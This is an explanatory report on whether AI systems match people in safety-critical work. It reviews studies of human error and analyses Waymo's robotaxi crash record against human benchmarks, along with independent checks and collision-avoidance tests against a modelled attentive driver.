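# Can current AI systems match people in safety-critical situations where human judgement fails?

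## How human judgement fails, and what it means to match it

In safety-critical work, such as driving a car, flying an airliner, sorting patients in an emergency department or watching a radar screen for missiles, a wrong decision can injure or kill someone. People do most of this work, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often and when they get it wrong. Machines now do some of it too. Software drives taxis with nobody at the wheel, some aircraft can take control from a pilot who does not respond, and patients and physicians put medical questions to general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. The question is whether these machines do any better than people in situations where human judgement fails.

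Whether current AI systems can match people in these situations depends on the kind of human failure, which people the systems are compared with, and which parts of the task are measured. A driver falling asleep and a reactor crew trusting a stuck gauge are both human failures, but a machine that solves one of these problems may do nothing for the other. A machine can also beat people over a whole task while doing worse than they do in a small set of hard situations.

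### Four kinds of failure

Most failures of judgement in this kind of work fall into one of four groups, though real accidents often combine them:

- Incapacity: a driver falls asleep on a motorway and the car drifts off the road.
- Inattention or overload: a radiologist searching a scan for one thing looks straight at another and does not report it.
- Too little information or time: a control-room crew waits for a reading to drop, and the gauge has jammed.
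- A situation for which no rule or training exists: an aircraft loses several systems at once, in a combination that no checklist covers.

Machines have their clearest advantage over people when human judgement fails through incapacity, because software does not get drunk or fall asleep. In the United States, crashes involving at least one driver over the usual legal alcohol limit killed 11,904 people in 2024, or 30 per cent of all road deaths, according to *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The figure includes every death in such a crash, whether or not alcohol caused it, so some of those people would have died even if everyone had been sober.

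Machines don't get tired, but ordinary tiredness raises human error rates less than unfamiliar tasks or time pressure can. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) reviewed some 25,000 papers and other sources, and kept 180 papers with usable error data, to update a method that hazardous industries use to estimate human error. They estimate that the error rate at the low point of the day, around three in the morning, is about 2.4 times the rate at the high point, around four in the afternoon. Each 24 hours without sleep adds roughly a fifth to the error rate. An unfamiliar task can multiply errors by up to 17, and time pressure by up to 11. These are worst-case multipliers, set partly by expert judgement, and they apply only to people who are still awake.

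Inattention can make people miss things they are looking directly at. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review article, describes a test in which 24 experienced radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. The test demonstrates how radiologists can miss things, but it doesn't give a clinical error rate because the gorilla was not a real abnormality.

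People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, even when finding them is their job. To test radiologists at closer to a clinical rate of cancer, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into the daily work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. With these added, about one case in a hundred showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same hundred cases in a single session, where half the cases were positive, and missed 12 per cent. The second reading was openly an experiment, so the frequency of cancer may not explain the whole difference. But a laboratory search task described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* showed a similar pattern. Volunteers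 missed 7 per cent of targets when they appeared in half the trials, 16 per cent when they appeared in a tenth, and 30 per cent when they appeared in one in a hundred.

Some of the most carefully collected data on missing information comes from nuclear power. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, compiles measured error rates for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. (This is a draft with data up to June 2020; the final version is NRC's *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025).) In one simulator exercise, crews had to start an emergency method of cooling the reactor once the water level in two steam generators fell below 12 per cent. The organisers had made two gauges stick, one at 16 per cent and the other at 14. Seven of ten crews failed to start the cooling when the real level fell below 12 per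 cent. In a flight simulator study in the same collection, inaccurate information was worse than none. Pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft failed to prevent a stall in about 8 per cent of cases with an accurate status display, 21 per cent with no display, and 74 per cent with an inaccurate one.

People often lack time because they are surprised. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) put 20 airline pilots through the same simulated stall twice. They announced the stall one time. The other time, the pilots believed that the experiment had moved on to something else, and the stall began as they turned from the instruments to answer a question. Sixteen pilots started the recovery correctly when they expected the stall, and six did when they were surprised. The average first response took 2.0 seconds when they expected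 it and 4.1 seconds when they did not, although the deliberate distraction accounts for some of that delay. All 20 pilots recovered the aircraft both times.

Situations without a rule or a drill are the hardest to measure. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) summarises a study of 18 Boeing 747 pilots by Casner, Geven and Williams. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies in the form they had practised, but the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arrived in an unfamiliar form. Error rates vary most widely in the German nuclear plant maintenance records that Xing and colleagues include, from about one in 10,000 for simple tasks that workers perform frequently to as high as one in three for tasks they perform extremely rarely.

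Even these are tasks that somebody has done before. An event without precedent has no record of successes and failures to count, so analysts ask experts for estimates instead. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that people can respond to such events by noticing that a scene feels wrong and slowing down, which gives them time to work out what to do. That description seems right, but he bases it on experience and gives no success rate.

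### Which human?

Matching human judgement can mean meeting any of at least four standards. The average-human benchmark is the failure rate of everyone who does the task, including people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compares its crash record with this benchmark. A stricter standard is the performance of an attentive, competent person. For driving, engineers use the attentive-driver reference, a model of how a sober driver who is watching the hazard would react. The other two standards are the performance of the best expert available and that of the person who actually failed in the incident being studied.

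The choice of human benchmark can determine the result. An average of all drivers includes people who drink and people who speed. Drivers over the alcohol limit made up a fifth of drivers in fatal US crashes in 2024, by NHTSA's count, and driving well above the speed limit makes a crash about 13 times as likely, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016). Software that drove like a sober, rested, law-abiding person would therefore beat the average without any special skill. In the mammography experiment, a program that missed 20 per cent of the cancers would have done better than the radiologists did in their clinic but worse than they did in the laboratory.

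Accident reports lead readers to compare an AI system with the person who failed, but that is the weakest test. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the car to watch for errors. Macrae (2022) reanalysed the investigation reports in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* and notes that the operator had looked away from the road for 34 per cent of the drive, and 23 times in its last three minutes. Almost any working collision-avoidance system would have done better than this operator.

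The car's own system did not prevent the crash. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each change erased the history it needed to predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a built-in delay meant to prevent false alarms held back any action for one second. Even then it was not designed to brake hard, because its designers had assigned that job to the operator. Macrae argues that automation moves human fallibility to other places, such as design decisions and the supervision of operators, rather than removing it. This crash seems to support that view. The operator and the software depended on each other, so comparing "the human" with "the machine" as rivals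 would be misleading.

### Overall and conditional reliability

Suppose a task involves a million situations, 1,000 of them so rare that people get little practice with them and machines get little data. People fail in one of every 10,000 routine situations and one of every 100 rare ones. A machine fails in one of every 100,000 routine situations and five of every 100 rare ones. These numbers are invented to illustrate a plausible pattern.

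| Situations | Number | Failures by people | Failures by the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 999,000 | about 100 | about 10 |
| Rare | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 110 | about 60 |

The machine is safer overall, with little more than half the failures, but it is five times worse in the rare situations. Overall reliability is the success rate across all situations, while conditional reliability is the success rate in a particular kind of situation. A passenger choosing a taxi for an ordinary trip cares mostly about overall reliability, but a firefighter standing in front of that taxi at a blocked street cares about conditional reliability.

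The overall result also depends on how common the rare situations are. If they made up about 2,250 in a million instead of 1,000, people and the machine would each fail around 122 times, with no change in the skill of either. If they were more common than that, people would be safer than the machine. A company could pass that point without altering any software by moving its cars from quiet suburbs to a city full of building sites. The count also treats all failures as equally bad, but in practice a failure in a rare situation may well be the fatal one.

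Ordinary operating data provide little evidence about failure rates in the rare column. Ten thousand situations drawn at random would include about ten rare ones, and a machine that fails in 5 of every 100 rare situations would produce, on average, only 0.5 failures. That is too little evidence to distinguish its failure rate from 1 in 100, so testers have to find rare situations deliberately or stage them.

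Failures in the table would fall to about 20 if the machine took every routine situation and a person took every rare one. Robotaxi companies already do something like this with remote assistants whom the car can call for help, and Koopman describes current services as a hybrid of computer and human driver. But the figure of 20 assumes a perfect handover, meaning the transfer of control or a decision between machine and person. In practice, the car has to recognise that it needs help, and the assistant then has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to act, and choose correctly. An assistant called into a confusing scene at short notice is also working under time pressure on something unfamiliar, the two conditions with the high multipliers in Bell and Williams's review.

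### What the machine is allowed to attempt

Machines usually face a narrower task than the people they are compared with. A system's operating domain is the set of roads, weather, tasks or patients that its makers design it for and that they or a regulator allow it to handle. A robotaxi may stay off certain roads or stop running in heavy snow, while national crash statistics include people driving in those conditions. To compare the two fairly, researchers need to restrict the human figures to the same conditions, or at least state that they have not done so.

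A system also needs a fallback state for when it cannot continue. Regulators call this a minimal risk condition, and for a car it usually means stopping. How safe that is depends on where the car stops. Stopping at the kerb removes most of the danger, but blocking a fire station's exit creates a new one. An aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Uber's test car relied on its operator as the fallback, so it had no fallback while she was looking down.

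The last distinction is between conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote, and learned systems, which get their behaviour from training data. This changes how they fail in unfamiliar conditions. Koopman gives the example of a car trained only on sunny days, which may well struggle in rain. More data would help with rain, but some gaps are harder to anticipate because each element of the scene is ordinary and only the combination is new. For example, drivers can stop and then go at a stop sign on a fixed post, but when a road worker is holding the sign on a pole, they must wait until the worker turns it round. He adds that learned systems tend to be overconfident in these cases, so they may not request help.

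Written rules fail too, but an engineer can usually find the rule responsible. Many real systems combine written rules with learned software. In the Uber crash, the one-second delay was a conventional design decision, added to software that had to recognise a pedestrian. Some of the evidence on machines that rescue incapacitated people comes entirely from conventional automation, including Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter aircraft away from the ground when its pilot does not. This evidence is labelled "conventional automation" in the cases that follow, because success with a fixed rule in a well-understood emergency is weak grounds for expecting a learned system to cope with a situation its training data did not contain.

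## Waymo's crash record on city streets against the average driver

Waymo's robotaxis probably have the largest public record of a learned system doing safety-critical work with no person at the controls. Through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 92 million of them in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

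Waymo compares those miles with the average-human benchmark on a web page it updates as new federal crash data come out. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault and injuries to people inside or outside the Waymo. The last two columns below are calculated from the rates and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes |
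|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 1,020 | about 180 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 437 | about 80 |

These are reductions of 95, 82 and 82 per cent. The figure for serious injuries depends on only about three crashes, so chance could have changed it a lot. For three observed crashes, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.6 to 8.8. But even 8.8 serious crashes would be 85 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

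Waymo's injury rate varies little from city to city, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is the main reason the reduction is 90 per cent in San Francisco but only 65 per cent in Los Angeles. The size of the reduction therefore depends as much on how the benchmark is built as on how the cars drive.

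### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo starts with police crash records from the counties where its cars operate and official estimates of the miles people drove there. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because it counts its own cars that way. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower number would make them look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

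It then keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars use, which removes freeways from both the crashes and the miles. It excludes parked vehicles from both the Waymo and the human data. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data do not list an untouched vehicle as part of a crash. This applies the same rule to Waymo and human drivers, but if a driver swerved around a badly placed robotaxi and hit a tree, the crash would not appear in Waymo's rate.

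Waymo then raises the any-injury benchmark to account for unreported crashes, which NHTSA estimates make up 32 per cent of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags. People probably fail to report some of those too, so these two comparisons may slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

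Waymo also adjusts for location, because crash rates are higher in dense districts than in quiet ones and robotaxis go where their customers are. It divides each city into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by its own mileage there. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark understates the risk for a fleet that does more night driving than the average motorist. Snow has little effect on the comparison, since none of the five areas gets much of it.

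Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals, treating crashes as random events that occur at a steady rate. People drive billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the much smaller number of Waymo crashes. The intervals account only for chance and leave out any error in the 32 per cent correction, which Waymo could not estimate. That correction is a national figure and may be wrong for any one city.

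### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. In this table, "expected" means the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to the benchmark. A dash means Waymo's charts have no figure for that type.

| Crash type | Injury crashes: expected | Injury crashes: Waymo | Airbag crashes: expected | Airbag crashes: Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
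| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 241 | 12 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 57 | 34 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Follow-on from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 30 | 19 |
| Head-on | – | – | 13 | 9 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | – | – |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | – | – |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | – | – |

Intersections account for nearly two thirds of Waymo's reduction in crashes that set off an airbag. Waymo had 95 per cent fewer of these crashes at intersections than the average driver, but only 41 per cent fewer front-to-rear ones. The differences for head-on and follow-on airbag crashes are small enough to be due to chance.

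Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them the Waymo is probably the car in front. In June 2026, a speeding SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, crossed two lanes just before 3 a.m. and hit a Waymo stopped at a red light, which probably could have done little to avoid the crash. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the report to NHTSA reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

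Simple arithmetic supports this reading. In a two-car rear-end crash, one car hits the other. A car that never hit anyone, but was hit from behind as often as other cars, would therefore have half the benchmark rate of rear-end crashes. Waymo's reductions of 41 per cent for airbag deployments and 48 per cent for injuries are close to that 50 per cent reduction.

Independent data support this. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that driverless Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the Waymos 40 per cent less often, but this figure was based on 13 crashes and the difference could be due to chance.

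The intersection result is more impressive, because a car that made no mistakes would still be in many crashes caused by other drivers. The 95 per cent reduction suggests that Waymo's cars also avoid many of these, for example by waiting when somebody runs a red light. Route choice may contribute too. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for the part of town but not for the manoeuvre, so avoiding difficult left turns would lower a car's crash rate relative to the benchmark.

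### Which human failings the gain removes

Claims Journal asked Eric Teoh, the IIHS study's lead author, whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers because they don't eat, use phones or turn round to shout at children (*Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026). "I think that's literally correct," he answered, and added that they don't get drunk and, as far as IIHS knows, don't speed.

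The crash types fit this explanation. Drunk, drowsy or speeding drivers run off the road, and Waymo had no single-vehicle airbag crashes where people would have had 54. Drivers who misjudge a gap in traffic turn across the path of an oncoming car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, across all US operators, these turning crashes made up less than half as large a share of driverless cars' crashes as of human drivers' crashes. However, Jang used an AI model to classify the crash reports, and one check that didn't rely on the model's classifications could not confirm the result.

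Nobody can say how much of the gain comes from avoiding each human failing. Police often record whether a driver in a crash had been drinking, but nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk or distracted, so there is no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers to compare with Waymo's. Waymo gives this as its reason for not publishing such a comparison, and uses the attentive-driver reference only in other kinds of test. About 30 per cent of US road deaths happen in crashes with a drunk driver, so software that drove like the average person, but sober, would fall far short of reductions of 80 or 95 per cent. Constant attention and obeying the speed limit probably account for much of the rest, and sensors that cover every direction at once may also help.

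### Outside checks and criticism

Teoh and colleagues used a different method from Waymo's, reading the reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. After removing incidents such as scrapes in car parks, they had 736 crashes left and judged 22 per cent of these at least possibly reportable. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent below that of human drivers.

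That is almost the same as Waymo's 82 per cent, although the underlying rates are very different. Waymo raises the human rate to include unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues leave the human rate unadjusted and exclude the Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

Waymo and IIHS differ most in their estimates for human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most. Waymo's choice seems fairer for this purpose, but even against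 the lower IIHS benchmark, Waymo's full injury rate in the city, 0.67, is 47 per cent lower.

A more serious complication is that robotaxis drive many miles empty, so there are fewer people for a crash to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty. Jang found that 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes injured somebody, against 66 per cent of comparable human ones, and that empty vehicles explained about 42 per cent of this gap. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag deployments is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats cannot be the main reason for Waymo's results, though they probably exaggerate the injury reduction somewhat.

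Insurance claims allow a comparison that does not depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, and Waymo compared liability claims, which other people bring against a driver or operator for harm. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general population of drivers. Compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

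Quartz reported in July 2026 that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. They have a point, since even the IIHS study relied on Waymo for mileage data and crash reports, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for making such comparisons well. Company reports can also affect the results. In 26 crashes where the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, the AI model in Jang's study identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle from the operator's written account only 7 times.

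Waymo responds to doubts about its data by saying that anyone can check them. It publishes its mileage, the federal report number of each crash and the files behind its charts, and NHTSA can investigate a company that leaves crashes out. In June 2025, Waymo narrowed its main page to injuries and airbag deployments, saying that these measure safety more directly (Waymo, 2025). It still offers rates for minor crashes as a download. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Waymo (2026), thinks the consistency of the results across cities strengthens the conclusions.

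The larger gap in the data concerns Waymo's competitors. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles in full. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash, and warns that the federal system could not keep up with a large expansion.

The operator most comparable to Waymo is Cruise, which stopped driverless service in October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that companies had filed with California regulators and found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco than for Waymo's. But Cruise had reported only about three quarters of a million driverless miles by then, and Waymo about one million. Teoh and colleagues later counted 41 reportable crashes involving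 driverless Cruise cars, but could not calculate a crash rate without full mileage. They thought the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 per cent of these crashes, compared with 16 per cent for Waymo. Waymo's record therefore provides little evidence about driverless cars in general.

### Deaths are still too few to compare

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths alone, so it does not report them separately from serious injuries. Researchers at the RAND Corporation predicted this problem in 2016. According to their abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, driverless cars would need to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Fleets of that time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far.

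The calculation for the smallest of these distances assumes that deaths happen at random at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. A fleet with no deaths in *n* miles can therefore rule out any rate above 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence, a result known as the rule of three. RAND used a US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years of non-stop driving.

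Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly RAND's minimum, and at more than four million miles a week it could cover that distance again in about 16 months. RAND was right that nobody could drive that far before putting the cars into service, but a large commercial fleet can do it afterwards.

The minimum applies only if nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and a count that ignores fault would include a death the Waymo did not cause. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man, who was thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane and died. That crash was outside the five areas and the period, but the same thing could happen in any of the five areas.

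The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. A closer comparison is the IIHS data for city streets, where about 2.2 human-driven vehicles per 100 million miles were in a fatal crash. At that rate, about six vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. Two of Waymo's were, so the difference could still be chance, though zero would have been strong evidence of an improvement. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, provides local benchmarks for 50 urban areas so that Waymo and others can make this comparison later.

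Waymo's software changes as its cars drive more miles, so more miles will not resolve every question about its safety. Waymo pools data from all its releases, as researchers commonly do for other safety technology, and points out that recent miles make up most of the total. But a new fault in the latest release could go unnoticed in the pooled data for some time, especially if it shows up only in rare situations.

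### Hazards that people handled

Crash records count drivers' failures but contain almost nothing about the times they handled something unusual safely. At the benchmark rate, a human driver is in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or roughly once in 20 years of ordinary driving. In those years the same driver may have followed a police officer's hand signals through an intersection where the traffic light was out, backed away from a flooded street and slowed down because something looked wrong. These successes aren't recorded, so there is nothing to compare with Waymo's record.

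The crash data measure overall reliability rather than reliability in particular situations. To work out how often people or machines fail at junctions with broken lights, for example, researchers need to know how many such junctions each encountered and how many crashes happened there. Police records supply only the crashes. Waymo's cars could therefore have failed many times at these junctions despite their excellent average, especially in ways that don't count as crashes, such as blocking a fire engine without touching it.

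Waymo argues that its cars' crash rates could not be so low unless the cars could handle many of the challenges that people meet in a lifetime. This is convincing for common hazards, such as pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week and meet these hazards regularly, so a weakness in handling them would show up quickly. The argument is much less convincing for a situation that arises once in ten million miles. Remote assistants may also have helped the cars with some of the rare hazards in the record.

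Waymo's published figures cover only surface streets because its cars have not yet driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides benchmarks for freeways.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators at the wheel. It includes collisions that happened only when Waymo simulated what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over, so it shows some of the crashes that operators prevented. Police records contain no similar data for ordinary drivers, so researchers have to stage or simulate a particular hazard to compare how people and machines handle it.

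## Staged tests of self-driving cars against an attentive driver

Certain hazards are too rare in ordinary driving to show how well a car handles them, so developers stage them on closed tracks and in simulation. They can repeat the same conflict, such as another car running a red light, thousands of times, and test each new version of the software before it carries passengers. Staged tests also directly measure how reliably a car responds once a hazard arises, and testers can put a model of an attentive driver in the same situation for comparison.

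*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the collision avoidance test that Waymo used before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo has changed its software since, so the results are out of date, but the method is still a good guide to how such tests work. The test covers only conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. It leaves out broken sensors and other hardware faults, which Waymo tests separately.

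### Where the scenarios come from

Waymo's engineers first listed possible conflicts by combining types of road user, positions, manoeuvres and traffic signals. They removed combinations that could not end in a collision or lay outside the operating domain, and added complications such as low sun, a steep hill or a truck blocking the view. They then checked the list against federal crash databases and video of real crashes and near-crashes.

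Testing cars for a new city requires new scenarios. Waymo's cars came across more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds about 50 times as often in San Francisco as in suburban Chandler, Arizona. The engineers therefore added scenarios in which somebody breaks out of a crowd into the road. In another new scenario, a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

Most scenarios started on a test track, where drivers acted out the conflict at a safe distance and mannequins replaced pedestrians in the riskier scenes. The engineers loaded the recorded sensor data into a simulator, where they could move the other vehicle closer or speed it up. They built some scenes entirely in software, including those with high speeds or trams. All the scored runs took place in the simulator, using the same driving software as the cars. To check the simulator, the engineers repeated about 70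 scenarios on the track with soft dummies and required the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track did.

The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues compared it with 419 simulated collisions, based on moments in road testing when the test driver had taken over, and found that it did not cover 106 of them, or a quarter. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway unexpectedly. The engineers added the missing conflicts, which they could do only because a Waymo had already encountered each one on the road.

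### How Waymo models an attentive driver

Waymo's reference for an attentive driver in this test is NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which consists of a response time, a way of braking and a way of swerving.

The response time comes from Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*. Simpler models give a driver the same reaction time in every situation, but people respond sooner to an abrupt event than to one that develops slowly. The Waymo researchers treat a response as a change of belief. A driver following another car assumes at first that it will keep moving, and evidence that it is braking hard builds up until the driver acts. Analysts mark when the surprising movement starts and when the evidence for it is complete. The time between these two moments is the ramp-up time, and the model is a straight line:

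response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The researchers fit this line to people who had their eyes on the road in real crashes and near-crashes.

NIEON brakes once the response time has passed. Its deceleration rises at 30 m/s³ to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², about 85 per cent of gravitational acceleration. It can also swerve towards a point four metres to one side. Waymo took the braking limits and the main swerving limits from what people did in real emergencies.

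NIEON is better than a real driver in two ways. It never looks away from the hazard, which nobody manages all the time. The simulator also runs braking alone, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right, then keeps the best result, while a person has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out.

Waymo makes the test stricter by lowering the intercept, which shortens every response by the same amount, much like picking a quicker group of people. It sets the intercept lower for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, because pedestrians and cyclists are more likely to be severely injured. Kusano and colleagues do not report either value, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how strict the test was.

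### The simpler drivers in UN Regulation 157, and a worked cut-in

Regulators also use an attentive driver as a reference. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) says the regulation requires these systems to avoid every collision that is "reasonably preventable", judged by simulating a skilled and attentive human driver.

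The regulation offers two models of this driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes one as a Japanese model built around a reaction time, with values from emergency braking experiments on trained drivers. The other uses fuzzy logic, which grades danger on a scale instead of sorting situations into safe and unsafe. Both models respond only by braking, and they apply when a vehicle cuts in or when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane or slows down. NIEON can also swerve, and Waymo uses it at junctions and in encounters with pedestrians and cyclists.

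A cut-in shows how much the choice of reference matters. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car cuts in 18 metres ahead at 20 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s. The driver only has to slow to 20 m/s, which uses up 7.4 metres of the gap with NIEON's braking. A full stop from 30 m/s would take about 58 metres of braking. All the drivers in this table brake equally hard and do not swerve, and their reaction times are invented for illustration.

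| Driver | Reaction time | Gap used while reacting | Gap needed in total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted person | 2.0 s | all 18 m | 27.4 m | Hits the other car before braking, 36 km/h faster than it |
| Model with a fixed reaction time | 1.2 s | 12 m | 19.4 m | Hits it about 17 km/h faster |
| NIEON-style attentive driver | 1.0 s | 10 m | 17.4 m | Avoids it with 0.6 m to spare |
| Fast software | 0.5 s | 5 m | 12.4 m | Avoids it with 5.6 m to spare |

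Software that took 1.2 seconds to react would hit the other car. It would match the model with the fixed reaction time but do worse than the NIEON-style driver, so whether the collision counts against the software depends on a 0.2-second difference in the reference driver's reaction time.

The NIEON-style response time of 1.0 seconds is based on an intercept of 0.7 seconds, a slope of 0.6 and an abrupt cut-in with a ramp-up time of 0.5 seconds. With a gap of 16 metres, a driver with this response time would also crash, while one with an intercept of 0.5 seconds would need only 15.4 metres and avoid the collision. If the other car took two seconds to drift across, the response time with the 0.7-second intercept would rise to 1.9 seconds, but the fixed model would still respond in 1.2. A fixed response time can therefore be too lenient in sudden conflicts and too demanding in slow ones.

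### What the 2022 tests found

Waymo scored its software and NIEON on two measures. The first was the number of collisions, excluding those in which the car was stationary or was hit only in the rear. The second was the number of serious injury events, meaning collisions with an estimated chance of serious injury at or above a set threshold. The simulator estimated this chance from the speed and direction of impact. The threshold was 5 per cent for collisions between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians, and 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Software that could not avoid a collision could still do well on the second measure by slowing down enough beforehand.

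To pass, the software had to do at least as well as NIEON on both measures in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians or cyclists. The grouping stops good results in one kind of conflict from hiding bad results in another. Waymo's software passed, but Kusano and colleagues do not say how many collisions either driver had, so the margin is unknown.

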